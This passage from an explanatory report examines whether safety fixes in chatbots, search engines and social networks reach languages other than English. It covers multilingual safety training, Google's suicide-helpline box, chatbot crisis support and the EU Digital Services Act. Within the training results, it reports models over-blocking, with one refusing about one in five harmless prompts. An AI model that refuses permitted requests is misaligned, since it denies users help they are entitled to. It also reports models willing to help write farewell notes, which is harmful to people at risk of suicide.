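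Adding more languages to the training data seems to help in most other experiments. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) reports that training only on high-resource languages did consistently worse than including other languages, on both tests and with both models. In a small experiment for BlueDot Impact's *Multilingual Safety Alignment Is Not “Just Translate the Prompt”*, training in several languages improved safety, and it helped more when the researcher also translated the reasoning text the model learned from.

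Neuwinger and colleagues tested this on a larger scale, with training prompts in 44 languages. They first trained each model on examples of refusals and helpful answers, then on pairs of its own answers, one better than the other. The table gives results before and after both stages for models that already had some safety training. The first two measures are averages over many languages, and the last is a standard test of school mathematics.

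| Model | Unsafe rate | Over-blocking | Mathematics score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | 21.5% → 2.9% | 2.7% → 19.8% | 83.0 → 76.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.9% → 2.0% | 4.5% → 5.3% | 84.0 → 68.5 |
| Apertus-8B | 10.3% → 1.4% | 10.3% → 6.3% | 63.3 → 51.4 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 2.3% → 1.3% | 23.2% → 6.0% | 80.2 → 72.4 |

Safety improved almost as much in languages missing from the training data as in those it covered. This is the best evidence here that fixing the model itself can also protect languages the fix didn't include. It does not show that training in English alone would have worked as well, because the models were trained on 44 languages.

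The improvement may also be smaller than it looks, because Neuwinger and colleagues produced their training and test prompts by the same process, though from different original requests. On PolyTox, an outside test of toxic language, Llama's unsafe rate rose from 4.4% to 6.1% and Apertus-8B's from 4.7% to 5.8%, while the other two models improved.

Model-side fixes can have side effects. All four models got worse at mathematics, by 7 to 16 points, and Olmo began to refuse about one in five harmless prompts. A faulty filter can also block good answers, but it doesn't affect the model's other abilities. The researchers attribute the loss of general ability to their aggressive training method, so a large developer with better general training data might avoid much of it.

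A model's training before the safety stage also limits how well a fix works in other languages. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a research review, notes that several studies identify the amount of text in a language during that earlier training as the main bottleneck. A company can't remove that bottleneck with a quick round of refusal training after an incident.

### Editing a behaviour or a fact

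A more targeted approach is to intervene only on the parts of a model that produce a harmful behaviour. *SEDATE* (2026) identifies a set of neurons, the small computing units of a model, that are active in aggressive output across languages. One intervention on this shared set reduced unsafe output in all seven languages tested. In a version of Mistral trained to follow instructions, the unsafe rate in English fell by 40 percentage points. In the equivalent version of Llama, the largest drop was about 15 points, in Japanese. A safety classifier, Llama Guard 3, judged the outputs automatically, so the results depend on how well it works in each language.

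*SEDATE* concerns a general tendency towards harm, whereas many incidents involve a single false claim, such as that boiling makes any wild mushroom safe. Developers can try to correct such a claim with knowledge editing, which changes selected weights so that the model gives a new answer to a particular question. A model may use the same neurons for aggression in many languages but not for facts about mushrooms, so *SEDATE* doesn't show whether a correction made in English would also appear in Portuguese.

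The company would have to test that directly. It could ask the mushroom question in several English wordings, then in Portuguese, Hindi and any other language its product supports. It should also ask about foods that boiling does make safe, such as kidney beans, to check that the edit hasn't made the model warn people against those too, in Hindi or any other language.

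## Do fixes reach other languages with time?

Most of the tests described so far examined products that were only a few years old, so they can't show whether gaps between languages close with time. Google's suicide-prevention box has a longer record, since it launched in the United States in 2010. It appears above the search results when a query suggests that the user may be thinking about suicide, and it gives a helpline for their country. By 2021, the box had nearly caught up with the English version in German, Japanese and Korean, but it had improved little or not at all in Hindi, Telugu and Mandarin.

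Like many fixes in AI products, the box depends on both language and place. The software has to recognise the query in the person's language, and somebody has to supply a phone number that works where they are.

### The box in 2017

In November 2010 Google extended the box to 13 more countries, among them Germany, Italy and Sweden. It estimated that calls to the American helpline had risen by 9% since the launch. Scherr, Haim and Arendt (2019), in *Equal access to online information?*, tested how often the box appeared seven years after the launch.

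The researchers rented Amazon servers in 11 countries so that Google would treat the searches as local. On each server, a program opened a new browser with no history, went to the country's Google site and typed a phrase from one of three lists. The first list held phrases about ways to die, which the researchers call harmful searches. The second held help-seeking searches, such as how to overcome suicidal thoughts, and the third held unrelated words. Local suicide-prevention experts and native speakers translated the phrases and suggested more. The program ran about 1.6 million searches in three rounds, and the unrelated words never triggered the box.

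In July 2017, harmful searches brought up the box 92% of the time in the United States, the United Kingdom, Ireland and Australia. The rate was 36% in Japan, 22% in Germany, 20% in Brazil and South Korea, and 11% in India. The box never appeared in Canada or Singapore. Help-seeking searches brought it up less often overall: 55–64% of the time in the first four countries, 13% in Germany and never in the other six.

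These searches used each country's main language, so they can't separate the effect of language from that of location. The last round separated the two by running the same phrases in several languages from servers in one country. In India, harmful searches triggered the box 91% of the time in English, 10% in Hindi and never in Telugu, a language with tens of millions of speakers. In Singapore, the rate was 92% in English and zero in Mandarin. In a university press release, *English speakers more likely to receive automated suicide prevention advice* (2018), Haim attributes the differences primarily to language.

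The launch history supports Haim. Google's 2010 list included Germany but not India, yet in 2017 an English search in Mumbai was about four times as likely to show the box as a German search in Frankfurt. But location also mattered, since the figure for Canada was zero.

In the election tests, a refusal could deprive a voter of a correct answer. Showing a helpline number to someone who doesn't need it does little harm, so Google could have loosened its rules in Hindi. Scherr and colleagues concede that the helpline box takes up advertising space and that some users might find it upsetting or intrusive, but they consider many false alarms preferable to one missed chance to save a life. They also suggest that a company might leave such a feature alone after launch because further checking takes work and brings little public credit when the first version is already better than nothing.

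### What had changed by 2021

Scherr, Arendt and Haim repeated the test in March and April 2021, using the same lists in 17 countries and 16 languages (*Algorithms without frontiers?*). The table shows how often the box appeared. Where only the change from 2017 was available, I added it to the 2017 rate.

| Language and country | Harmful searches, 2017 | Harmful searches, 2021 | Help-seeking searches, 2021 |
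|---|---|---|---|
| English, United States | 92% | 100% | 68% |
| English, Canada | 0% | 100% | 69% |
| English, India | 91% | 100% | 68% |
| Japanese, Japan | 36% | 92% | 34% |
| Korean, South Korea | 20% | 92% | 54% |
| German, Germany | 22% | 90% | 76% |
| Portuguese, Brazil | 20% | 27% | 41% |
| Hindi, India | 10% | 13% | 0% |
| Telugu, India | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mandarin, Singapore | 0% | 0% | 0% |
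| French, France | not tested | 100% | 57% |
| Spanish, United States | not tested | 94% | 25% |
| Italian, Italy | not tested | 17% | 0% |
| Malay, Singapore | not tested | 0% | 0% |
| Swedish, Sweden | not tested | 0% | 0% |

German therefore took 6.5 to 10.5 years from the German launch to approach the English rate. With only two measurements, nobody outside Google can say when in that period the change came, or whether it came all at once. Fixes can spread faster than this. Copilot's election block improved in German within weeks of a critical report.

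The large gains are more certain than the small ones. In the first study, each list held only 10 to 20 phrases, which the program typed over and over. Hundreds of thousands of searches show very precisely how Google treats those phrases, but are weaker evidence of how it treats the many others a person might use. On a list of 15 phrases, one more that works adds about 7 percentage points. A single phrase may therefore explain Brazil's rise from 20% to 27%, or the rise from 92% to 100% in several English-speaking countries, but it can't explain Germany's rise of 68 points.

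Scherr and colleagues report that India was the only country where the rate fell, by 2 points, but that figure comes from the first week of the 2021 test. A week later, Hindi searches showed the box 13% of the time, slightly more often than in 2017, so the rate for Hindi searches probably changed little.

The zeros probably have different causes. In South Africa the box appeared in neither English nor Afrikaans, which suggests that Google had not switched it on for the country. In India it appeared for every harmful search in English, so Google evidently had a helpline to show there but probably failed to recognise the searches in Telugu. To fix this, Google would have had to decide to launch the box in South Africa and find a partner to answer the phone, while in India it would have had to add Telugu phrases.

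Sweden was on Google's list in November 2010, yet the box never appeared in Swedish in the researchers' 2021 tests. Google may have withdrawn it, a later change to the search engine may have broken it, or it may have covered only phrases outside the researchers' list. If either of the first two explanations is right, Sweden had the fix and later lost it, and Google would have needed repeated tests to notice.

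Rates could also change quickly in English. In mid-March 2021, help-seeking searches triggered the box 68–69% of the time in the United States, Canada, India and Singapore. About two weeks later, the American rate was the same, but the other three had fallen to 36–37%. Scherr and colleagues present the later figures as a difference between English-speaking countries and do not discuss the fall. It is close to a drop from 13 to 7 working phrases out of 19, so Google may have changed how it treated a few phrases outside the United States. A difference between the phrase lists the researchers used in the two tests could also explain it. An auditor who tested only in March would have found nearly equal rates in all four countries.

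Small changes in wording also mattered. The same researchers had earlier found that adding the name of a celebrity who had died by suicide to a query that normally triggered the box made it disappear, and that adding the name of a drug made it appear much less often. The liver-test searches had the same weakness, since a short abbreviation brought back a summary that Google had removed.

Google did not answer the researchers' questions about either study. From outside, they could not tell whether it had left out phrases in other languages or translated them badly. After the first study, they had published their search lists to help Google improve the box. This may not explain the gains in German, Japanese and Korean, because the study had drawn particular attention to Hindi and Telugu, and the results in those languages did not change. Reusing published phrases also has a drawback, since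 a company could add exactly those phrases to its list and improve its score without helping anyone who words the question differently.

### The same fix on YouTube, Facebook and Instagram

A fix in one product can also fail to reach the same company's other products. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Suicide prevention content in multiple languages on major platforms* compared Google Search with YouTube, which Google owns, and Facebook with Instagram, both owned by the company now called Meta. Researchers entered three phrases, "suicide", "I want to kill myself" and "I want to die", in nine languages and noted whether a help message appeared.

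Of the four, Google Search showed help most often and YouTube least often. YouTube's results were mostly videos about warning signs, recovery or religion, but the top result for one Arabic search was a video about a young person's suicide, shown with a graphic still image. Google had the helplines and years of experience with the box, so a lack of either can't explain YouTube's poor result.

Facebook offered help for at least one phrase in every language except Arabic. It linked to a searchable list of partner organisations around the world, so it did not have to choose one number for each search. Instagram showed a full-screen support message in English, Spanish, Portuguese, French, Japanese and German when someone selected certain hashtags.

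In Google Search, the Spanish word *suicidio* brought up a helpline when the researchers set the country to Spain, but not when they set it to Mexico, Argentina or the United States. The American helpline had a Spanish service and website at the time, and the other two Spanish phrases did bring up its number in the United States. Google had therefore connected the helpline to Spanish searches but had apparently missed the most obvious word.

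The Stanford comparison is much smaller than the two Google studies. The team searched by hand from staff members' own Facebook accounts, using only three phrases per language. They found no help message for Arabic anywhere, but drew no firm conclusion because Arabic dialects differ and the chosen phrases may not be the usual ones in every country.

Stanford Internet Observatory also points out that before a company shows a helpline's number, it has to check that the organisation is qualified and can cope with the extra calls. Better software can't remove the need for this check. An American reporting line for child sexual exploitation received about 10,000 reports a year when it began in 1998 and over 16 million in 2019. Many suicide helplines depend on volunteers. A slow launch may therefore be the responsible choice in a country without a strong helpline, though this does not excuse the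 missing Spanish word in the United States.

### Helplines in chatbots

Chatbots, like search engines, have to recognise distress and then give the right helpline. A language model has an advantage over a search box that relies on a phrase list, because it can recognise distress in languages for which nobody has written one. But unless the product looks up the right helpline, the model may give whichever number was most common in its training text.

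In 2025 Pichowicz, Kotas and Piotrowski, of Wroclaw Medical University in Poland, published a test of 29 chatbots. According to Scienceline's *Mental health chatbots struggle with suicide warning signs, study finds* (2026), 24 were intended for mental-health care and five were general-purpose models, including ChatGPT and Gemini. The researchers sent each chatbot a series of increasingly alarming messages based on a standard scale for assessing suicide risk. They rated 15 chatbots marginal, 14 inadequate and none adequate.

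Twenty-three of the 29 chatbots suggested emergency care, but 18 of those first gave numbers for another country. At most five therefore offered a suitable number without being asked for a local one. Wroclaw Medical University's *AI in Mental Health Crisis* reports that most of the wrong numbers were American, and that only just over half of the chatbots gave the right number even after the researchers specified a location.

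Better language coverage alone would not have helped here, because a chatbot could translate its crisis message into perfect Polish and still give someone in Wroclaw an American number. The researchers therefore want correct local numbers to be part of a minimum standard, along with automatic escalation and a clear statement that the chatbot can't replace human help. *Between Help and Harm*, another evaluation of chatbots in mental-health crises, recommends up-to-date databases of local helplines that include opening hours and who may call. It also asks companies to provide similar levels of safety across languages.

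The largest companies now use such a database. OpenAI's *Crisis Helpline Support in ChatGPT* explains that ChatGPT gets its helplines from a company called ThroughLine and shows them based on the user's location. Anthropic uses the same supplier for Claude and says ThroughLine's network covers over 170 countries. Unlike most of the fixes described so far, corrections to this database have a simple way to spread. If ThroughLine corrects an outdated number, the correction can reach both chatbots in every language without either company retraining a model.

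Some evidence suggests that the change works. In December 2025 a reporter for The Verge disclosed suicidal thoughts to several chatbots. ChatGPT and Gemini immediately gave accurate resources for the reporter's country, and gave suitable ones for other countries when the reporter changed the apparent location. Replika, a companion app, ignored the first message and gave British resources only when the reporter repeated the request. This was one person's test, and changing the location does not show how the chatbots would respond in another language.

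Smaller products may be further behind. *Mental health app crisis support assessment framework* scored the crisis features of AI mental-health apps and found an average of 24.9 out of 65. The highest-scoring app, Wysa, got 40.3.

A directory of helplines is useful only if the product detects that someone needs one. On Claude.ai, a classifier scans conversations and triggers a banner with the helplines. Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* describes this detection system as separate from Claude itself. Claude can also suggest help in its answer, so someone may get support even if the classifier misses the message. Since Anthropic describes the banner as a feature of Claude.ai, a company that builds an app on Claude's API would presumably have to add its own.

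Anthropic reports that its late-2025 models responded appropriately to 98.6–99.3% of single messages that showed a clear risk. In longer conversations, the figure was 86% for Claude Opus 4.5, up from 56% for Opus 4.1. These results cover the models, not the banner, and Anthropic does not break them down by language. They therefore can't show whether the classifier, unlike Google's box, works as well in Hindi as in English.

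Anthropic does publish a language list for one part of Claude's crisis support, a safety plan that the banner can point to. The plan, made by the nonprofit Koko, is a short personal guide for getting through difficult moments. The list includes English, German, Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese, Russian, Japanese and Chinese, with more to come. Hindi and Arabic are missing, as they were from most of the help messages in the earlier search tests.

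Tests of crisis support in languages other than English are still rare. One exception is *EMPATH* (2026), which examines emotional-support chatbots in Mexican Spanish. It tests the product as people use it, including the software around the model, over several turns of conversation. It uses one country's Spanish because helplines, idioms and indirect ways of expressing distress in Mexico differ from those in English.

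Recent studies also suggest that counting helpline numbers is no longer enough to compare chatbot safety across languages. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) tested 17 chatbots in 150 scripted conversations each. The chatbots suggested outside help in every conversation, and in 99.7% of conversations they did so in the first reply. But when the simulated user kept refusing, some chatbots stopped suggesting help almost at once, while others repeated the suggestion through nearly all ten refusals. A comparison of languages that checked only the first reply could therefore miss a large gap in later replies.

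English speakers don't always get complete help either. *DistressBench* (2026) tested 25 leading models on 718 English conversations written by clinicians and crisis counsellors. In 35.3% of the conversations where a model fully recognised the crisis, it left out at least one recommended step, such as naming the specific crisis service. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, found newer models far less likely than older ones to encourage suicide. Most were still too willing to help with tasks such as farewell notes. Chatbots have improved, but these results do not show whether they improved equally in every language.

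### Labels, hate speech and advertisements on social media

Social networks have a longer record of uneven fixes than chatbots do. The comparison is imperfect, because a network judges what its users post, while a chatbot company judges what its own model writes. But both rely on classifiers and lists of known problems.

In 2020 the campaign group Avaaz examined about 100 false or misleading Facebook posts about the coronavirus in six languages. Its report, *How Facebook can Flatten the Curve of the Coronavirus Infodemic*, found that 29% of the English posts had no warning label, compared with 68% of the Italian and 70% of the Spanish posts. Facebook called the sample unrepresentative, but announced that it would notify people who had interacted with harmful false claims that it later removed. A year later Avaaz reported that Facebook had failed to act on 56% of false posts in major European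 languages other than English, compared with 26% in English. The two samples differ, so they can't show a trend, but there was still a gap between English and the other languages in the second.

Such labels depend on somebody recognising that a Spanish post makes the same claim as an English one that fact-checkers have already rejected. A chatbot company faces a similar task when it corrects a false answer in English and has to find the same answer in other languages. But it doesn't have to wait for users to post the claim, because it can ask its own model the question in each language.

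When only one of two languages has a classifier, moderation can remove too much in that language and too little in the other. Meta commissioned the consultancy BSR to review its moderation during the fighting in Israel and Gaza in May 2021. BSR's 2022 review found that Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew. Meta had removed too much Arabic content, while harmful posts in Hebrew had more often stayed up. Arabic speakers were arguably worse served despite having the classifier, because they lost legitimate posts. Meta accepted the recommendation to develop and deploy Hebrew classifiers.

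The investigative group Global Witness tested whether Meta's promises changed anything. In 2022 it submitted ads containing hate speech to Facebook and withdrew them before anyone could see them. In March, Facebook approved all the Burmese ads. In June, it approved a set in Amharic aimed at groups in Ethiopia. Meta replied that Facebook should not have approved them and pointed to its investment in local expertise and in Amharic. About a week later, Global Witness submitted two more ads, and Facebook approved both.

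In July the group tried again in Kenya, in Swahili and English. Facebook approved the Swahili advertisements. It first rejected some of the English ones for grammar and profanity, but approved them after Global Witness fixed those problems and left the hate speech in. Facebook approved two more advertisements after Meta published a statement on its preparations for the Kenyan election.

Each test used too few advertisements to give a reliable miss rate. The Kenyan result also counts against a purely linguistic explanation, since the English advertisements got through too. But the follow-up tests are unusually informative because they began after Meta knew about the problem and had described its remedy. Testers could run the same check within days of a company announcing a fix to its chatbot, using new prompts in the language of the original complaint and in several others.

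## Why do companies fix one language first, and what does the law require?

Meta knew that its hate-speech detection was weak in several languages before Global Witness submitted its first advertisement. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former product manager at the company (then called Facebook), gave internal documents to the US Congress and the American financial regulator. The documents are some of the best public evidence of why a large company protects some languages before others. They mostly date from 2019 to 2021 and concern a social network, so they are only indirect evidence about today's chatbot companies. *A whistleblower's power* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2021) reports that a Facebook spokesperson dismissed some of the findings as based on selected documents without context.

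### Whose complaints reach the company

Companies usually make quick fixes in response to complaints, so languages with many journalists, researchers and regulators probably get more of them. Critics of Facebook made this argument to the BBC, saying that the company concentrated on English posts from the United States because most of the pressure on its leaders came from there.

Facebook's complaint channels had a similar bias. Culliford and Heath (2021), in *Facebook knew about, failed to police, abusive content globally*, found that Facebook's rules for posts were not available in about half of the more than 110 languages its menus offered. An internal presentation from January 2021 described "a huge gap" in the process for reporting hate speech in Afghanistan's local languages. People who can't read the rules or the reporting form are less likely to complain, so a company that relies on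 complaints will underestimate the problem in those languages.

Outside pressure does seem to make companies act. In 2018, United Nations experts said people had widely used Facebook to spread hatred of Myanmar's Rohingya minority. A former employee told Culliford and Heath that Facebook then hired more staff for vulnerable countries. Copilot's election block improved in German within weeks of AlgorithmWatch's report.

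But complaints are not always enough. Google's suicide-prevention box didn't improve in Telugu after a study drew attention to that language. Next Billion Network, a group of organisations working mostly in Asia, Africa and the Middle East, repeatedly told Facebook about flaws in its reporting system. One defect hid the text accompanying some reported photos and videos, so reviewers could miss a death threat. Facebook fixed this defect in 2020.

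### Who can check the answer

An engineer who reads only English can see within seconds whether a fix works in English, but needs help to check it in Hindi. For example, Facebook's engineers struggled to detect domestic workers' reports of abuse by employers because the company couldn't flag words in Tagalog, the main language of the Philippines, according to MPR News' *Facebook's language gaps weaken screening of hate, terrorism* (2021). For Afghanistan, Facebook had no list of slurs to build a filter from.

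Even employing people who speak a language may not be enough. Arabic was Facebook's third most common language, but most of its Arabic moderators were Moroccan, and it had few or none from Yemen, Libya and the Gulf. Some moderators relied on Google Translate. Facebook concluded that nearly half of the Arabic removals that users appealed had been wrong.

Translation is an imperfect way to check safety fixes in other languages. *Linguistic Inequity in Facebook Content Moderation* describes a survey in which people saw objectionable and neutral posts in Mandarin or in English translation. English-speaking reviewers judged the harm in the translated posts differently from native Mandarin speakers. An engineer who checks a Mandarin fix through a translator could therefore approve an answer that a native speaker would find harmful.

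Checking a fix also requires test examples, which are scarce outside English. But a company with millions of Hindi-speaking users can pay people to write and label a few hundred in Hindi. *Think Outside the Data* (2025), a study of moderation in low-resource languages, argues that data scarcity is only part of the problem and also blames technology companies' monopoly on user data and their low investment in less profitable markets. For widely spoken languages, then, the lack of tests is probably more a result of a company's priorities than a separate reason for fixing one language first.

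### Where the money and the moderators go

Leaked figures show that Facebook focused its work against misinformation on the United States. One 2020 summary, reported by The Philadelphia Inquirer, put 84% of these efforts in the United States and 16% in the rest of the world. TIME's *The 5 Most Important Revelations From the 'Facebook Papers'* cites a document that splits the budget for time spent classifying misinformation 87% to 13%. North Americans made up about 10% of daily users. If that share is used for the United States, Facebook devoted roughly 47 to 60 times as much per user there as elsewhere.

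This ratio may overstate the usual difference, because it covers only work on misinformation and the United States held a presidential election in 2020. Monika Bickert, a Meta executive, told Business Standard that the number was "out of context". She said that most of the company's resources against misinformation dealt with content from outside the United States, and that over 80 fact-checking partners worked in more than 60 languages.

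Part of the imbalance may come from fixed costs. Every extra language needs its own reviewers, however few people use it. INACH, a network of groups that monitor online hate, lists 38 TikTok moderators for Bulgarian and 29 for Croatian. If each worked 40 hours a week, TikTok could keep about nine Bulgarian and seven Croatian moderators on duty around the clock, before accounting for holidays and sick leave. Adding Macedonian would require a new team, while twice as many Bulgarian posts might not require twice the staff.

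*Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* (Tonneau et al., 2025) compares the number of moderators with the amount of content in each language. The staff numbers come from reports that EU law requires, and the content estimates come from 375 million tweets and about 26,000 randomly chosen YouTube videos. X had about as many moderators for Italian as for Bulgarian, although Italian posts were 78 times as common. About 16 million X users in the EU lived in countries where X reported no moderators for the national language. The figure was about 8 million for LinkedIn and 7 million for Snapchat.

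Per post, X had about 7% as many moderators for Spanish and Arabic as for English, and about 9% as many for Portuguese. The real gaps may be smaller, because the staff figures are for X's EU service, while many Spanish posts come from Latin America. X might have had other Spanish-speaking moderators not counted in its EU reports.

Platforms did not always staff English most heavily. YouTube had more moderators relative to content in most EU languages than in English, with Spanish and Portuguese among the exceptions. X also had a higher ratio in German and Bulgarian than in English. Fixed costs could explain the Bulgarian ratio, since even a minimum team is large relative to so few posts, but German is too widely used for that to apply.

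Market size alone doesn't explain these patterns well. India was Facebook's largest market, with 340 million users. Yet according to an internal document, apparently from 2021, much anti-Muslim content went unflagged because the company lacked Hindi and Bengali classifiers. Facebook replied that it had introduced hate-speech classifiers for Hindi in 2018 and Bengali in 2020. Both could be true, because the company didn't add classifiers for violence and incitement in those languages until 2021.

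Revenue may explain which languages companies fix first better than user numbers do, since advertisers generally pay far more to reach an American than an Indian. De Gregorio and Stremlau's *Inequalities and Content Moderation*, which focuses on Africa, finds too few moderators and AI systems in markets that companies see as marginal for profit. But the published parts of the Facebook documents don't compare revenue by language, so they can't show how much of the difference between languages is due to revenue.

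### Whether national liability keeps fixes local

A company may also fix a problem only where a court or regulator can punish the company for it. Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) shows that official pressure varies widely between EU countries. In the first half of 2025, their authorities sent Meta 1,965 orders to act against illegal content on Facebook. Germany sent 744 of them, and Lithuania, with fewer than 3 million people, sent 457. Seven countries sent none, including Austria, which shares a language with Germany.

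These orders can lead Meta to remove a post worldwide. Meta first checks whether the post breaks its own rules, which apply everywhere, and removes it if so. If the post breaks only a national law, Meta may restrict access in that country. It follows the same two steps when users report content as illegal. User notices led to about 121,000 removals under Meta's own rules and about 5,200 restrictions under national law, so only about 4% of the notices that led to action resulted in a purely local restriction.

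National liability therefore probably explains who gets attention better than it explains how far a fix extends. The comparison is imperfect, since removing one post everywhere is much easier than recognising similar posts in every language. X's geoblock on Grok's images is a clearer case of a company tying a fix to national law.

### The companies' defence

Companies argue that they can't fix everything at once and should begin where they can prevent the most harm. Facebook told Culliford and Heath that it decided where to use AI based on market size and the risks in each country. Miranda Sissons, its director of human rights policy, said in Platformer's *The tier list* that this approach followed the United Nations' principles on business and human rights. Under these principles, a company considers how many people a problem affects, how severe it is, and whether the company can remedy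 it effectively. Sissons also pointed out that the United Nations has only six official languages, while Facebook had native speakers reviewing posts in more than 70.

Its plan for elections around the end of 2019 followed a ranking of this kind:

| Tier | Countries | Protection around elections |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Brazil, India, United States | Continuous monitoring from "war rooms", data dashboards, alerts to election officials |
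| One | Germany, Indonesia, Iran, Israel, Italy | Similar, with less enforcement and fewer alerts outside the election period |
| Two | 22 more countries | No war rooms |
| Three | All others | Review only if moderators passed material on |

Profit can't fully explain this list. Iran's government blocks Facebook, so the company could expect little revenue there, yet Iran ranked above France.

Such rankings are reasonable up to a point. Suppose a team needs a week to fix a harmful answer in each language, and the answer reaches one speaker in 100,000 every week. It then reaches 5,000 people a week in a language with 500 million speakers, and 200 in a language with 20 million. Fixing the larger language first prevents more harm. The order should reverse if the smaller language's country is at war and each harmful answer there does 30 times as much damage, because 200 × 30 is 6,000. In either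 case, the second group has to wait only one extra week, so the ranking doesn't justify a delay of several years.

Facebook also fell short of its own standard. In 2020 it had no misinformation classifiers for Myanmar, Pakistan or Ethiopia, all of which it had placed in its highest-risk group. It had no hate-speech classifiers for the Ethiopian languages Oromo and Amharic either. By October 2021 it said it could detect hate speech in both languages.

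The time needed to build a fix was a stronger reason for delay then than it is now. An internal note estimated that Facebook needed about a year to build hate-speech classifiers and improve enforcement in a country after making it a priority. The note recommended building classifiers for countries with lasting violence and relying on "rapid response tools" where violence was temporary. Astroware's eight-hour training run for 46 languages suggests that this work, apart from data preparation, is now much faster. A company can still reasonably release a fix in English first, but it would find a year's delay in Portuguese harder to justify.

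Companies still have to make choices because their budgets are limited. In a 2019 note, a Facebook employee wrote that the company was spending faster than budgeted on outside reviewers and would have to cut capacity. The company planned to make it harder for users to report hate speech, partly because reviewers found no violation in 75% of those reports. It would also close some reports automatically if few people had seen the post or the issue was not severe. A threshold based on views is likely to hurt speakers of small languages most, because even a post that reaches most of them may have few views.

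### What the Digital Services Act asks for

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's main law on online services. Its strictest duties apply to "very large" online platforms and search engines, meaning those with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. Two of its articles deal directly with language.

Article 34 requires these companies to assess the serious risks that their services, including their algorithms, create in the EU. They must do so at least once a year and before introducing functions likely to have a critical impact on those risks (EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *Regulation (EU) 2022/2065*, 2022). They must take into account "specific regional or linguistic aspects", including those specific to one country (Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*). They must also consider how their moderation systems affect the risks.

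This wording covers more than official languages. A company could hardly ignore Russian in Latvia or Arabic in Germany if many people there used its product in those languages. But the article doesn't set a maximum gap between languages or require a separate test in each one. A company could describe a weak Romanian filter in its assessment without necessarily having to raise it to the English standard. Article 35 does require companies to take reasonable and effective measures against the risks they find, so a large known gap would be hard to leave unfixed.

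Article 42(2) requires very large platforms to report how many people moderate content for the EU in each official language, along with their qualifications and language skills. Platforms must also report indicators of how accurate their automated moderation is in each official language. Tonneau and colleagues could make their comparison only because companies had to publish staff numbers.

### The first reports on a common template

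Companies originally chose their own formats, which made these reports hard to compare. The first reports on a common EU template were due at the end of February 2026, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026). Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, examined the reports of eight large platforms for the second half of 2025. The template includes accuracy, precision and recall for each of the EU's 24 official languages. For users' posts, recall is the equivalent of the block rate.

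| Platform | How it broke down its figures | Overall recall |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 24 languages | 52% |
| Instagram | 24 languages | 73% |
| LinkedIn | 22 languages | 87% |
| X | 7 languages | 98.7% |
| Snapchat | By country | 95% |
| TikTok | By country | 93.8% |
| YouTube | By country | 0.15% for users' content, 99.96% for advertisements |
| Pinterest | No breakdown | 93% |

The LinkedIn entry is uncertain, because Trujillo and colleagues state in another passage that it reported by country.

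Figures by country can hide the gaps between languages that the law is meant to reveal. Suppose 60% of the harmful posts in Belgium are in Dutch and 40% in French, and a platform catches 90% of the Dutch posts and 60% of the French ones. It would report 78% for Belgium, and nobody outside the company could see that French speakers were less protected. Snapchat said it generally doesn't track the language of content, or can't because of the type of content. If so, Snapchat itself may not know what share of harmful French posts it misses.

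Accuracy is also a poor measure when harmful posts are rare. Facebook reported an accuracy of 100%, a precision of 96% and a recall of 52%. Suppose 1,000 of a million posts break the rules. The system would catch 520 of them, miss 480 and wrongly flag about 22 harmless posts. It would still classify about 99.95% of all posts correctly, which rounds to 100%. If harmful posts were equally rare in Maltese, a system that caught none of them would still be 99.9% accurate. A regulator therefore needs the recall for each language to find where moderation is weak.

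Companies may define and measure recall differently, so these figures don't show which platform is safest. YouTube's 0.15% would mean its automation missed nearly all harmful user content. An error or an unusual definition seems more likely. Facebook's 52% may come from a harder test than X's 98.7%.

The staff numbers have problems too. Meta listed all its moderators as proficient in English, but only 4% worked exclusively in it, so counting proficient moderators may make English look far better staffed than it is. YouTube reported 6,024 moderators with no assigned language, without explaining what they did. X listed slightly more moderators proficient in English than it had moderators in total.

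### ChatGPT's new status

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine. OpenAI had declared 159.1 million average monthly users in the EU (PPC Land, 2026), about three and a half times the threshold for designation. OpenAI must comply with the additional duties within four months, "by January 2027", according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. These duties include assessing risks to elections, to minors and to users' physical and mental well-being.

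Article 34 applies to search engines, so OpenAI will have to consider language in its assessment. If ChatGPT gives accurate voting information in German but not in Hungarian, or recognises suicidal messages less reliably in Greek than in English, that difference is relevant. The first assessment is due by the date the duties begin to apply.

Article 42(2), which requires figures for each language, is most naturally read as covering very large platforms but not very large search engines. In the official text, reproduced in Prighter's *Article 42 Transparency reporting obligations*, paragraphs 1, 3 and 4 name both, but paragraph 2 names only platforms. Some commentators apply paragraph 2 to search engines too, which the text does not support. Article 42(2) therefore doesn't apply to ChatGPT under its current designation, though it would if the Commission also designated ChatGPT a platform.

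OpenAI must still publish a general transparency report by about the start of March 2027, two months after the duties begin, and then at least every six months. These reports include the accuracy and error rate of automated moderation, but OpenAI may give one figure for all languages. The DSA defines content moderation as action on material that users provide, so it is unclear how much the report would reveal about filters on the model's own answers. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) expect many questions about the designation to remain open until the Commission begins to supervise the service.

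The risk assessment should contain more about language, but the public will see it later. OpenAI must publish it, along with the measures it has taken, within three months of receiving an independent audit report. It may remove confidential information or details that would weaken the service's security, as long as it sends the full version to the regulators. A company could use this exception to withhold its miss rates by language, on the grounds that attackers would learn from them which language to use.

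The EU's AI Act adds its own governance and transparency duties to those in the DSA. But the DSA's risk assessments cover only risks in the EU, so Article 34 requires OpenAI to consider how ChatGPT's safeguards work for Portuguese speakers in Lisbon but not for those in São Paulo.

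## When should a fix stay local?

Applying every fix everywhere would give people in São Paulo the same protection as people in Lisbon. It would also spread rules that make sense in only one place, including some that a government imposed to keep people uninformed.

### Censorship rules that crossed a border

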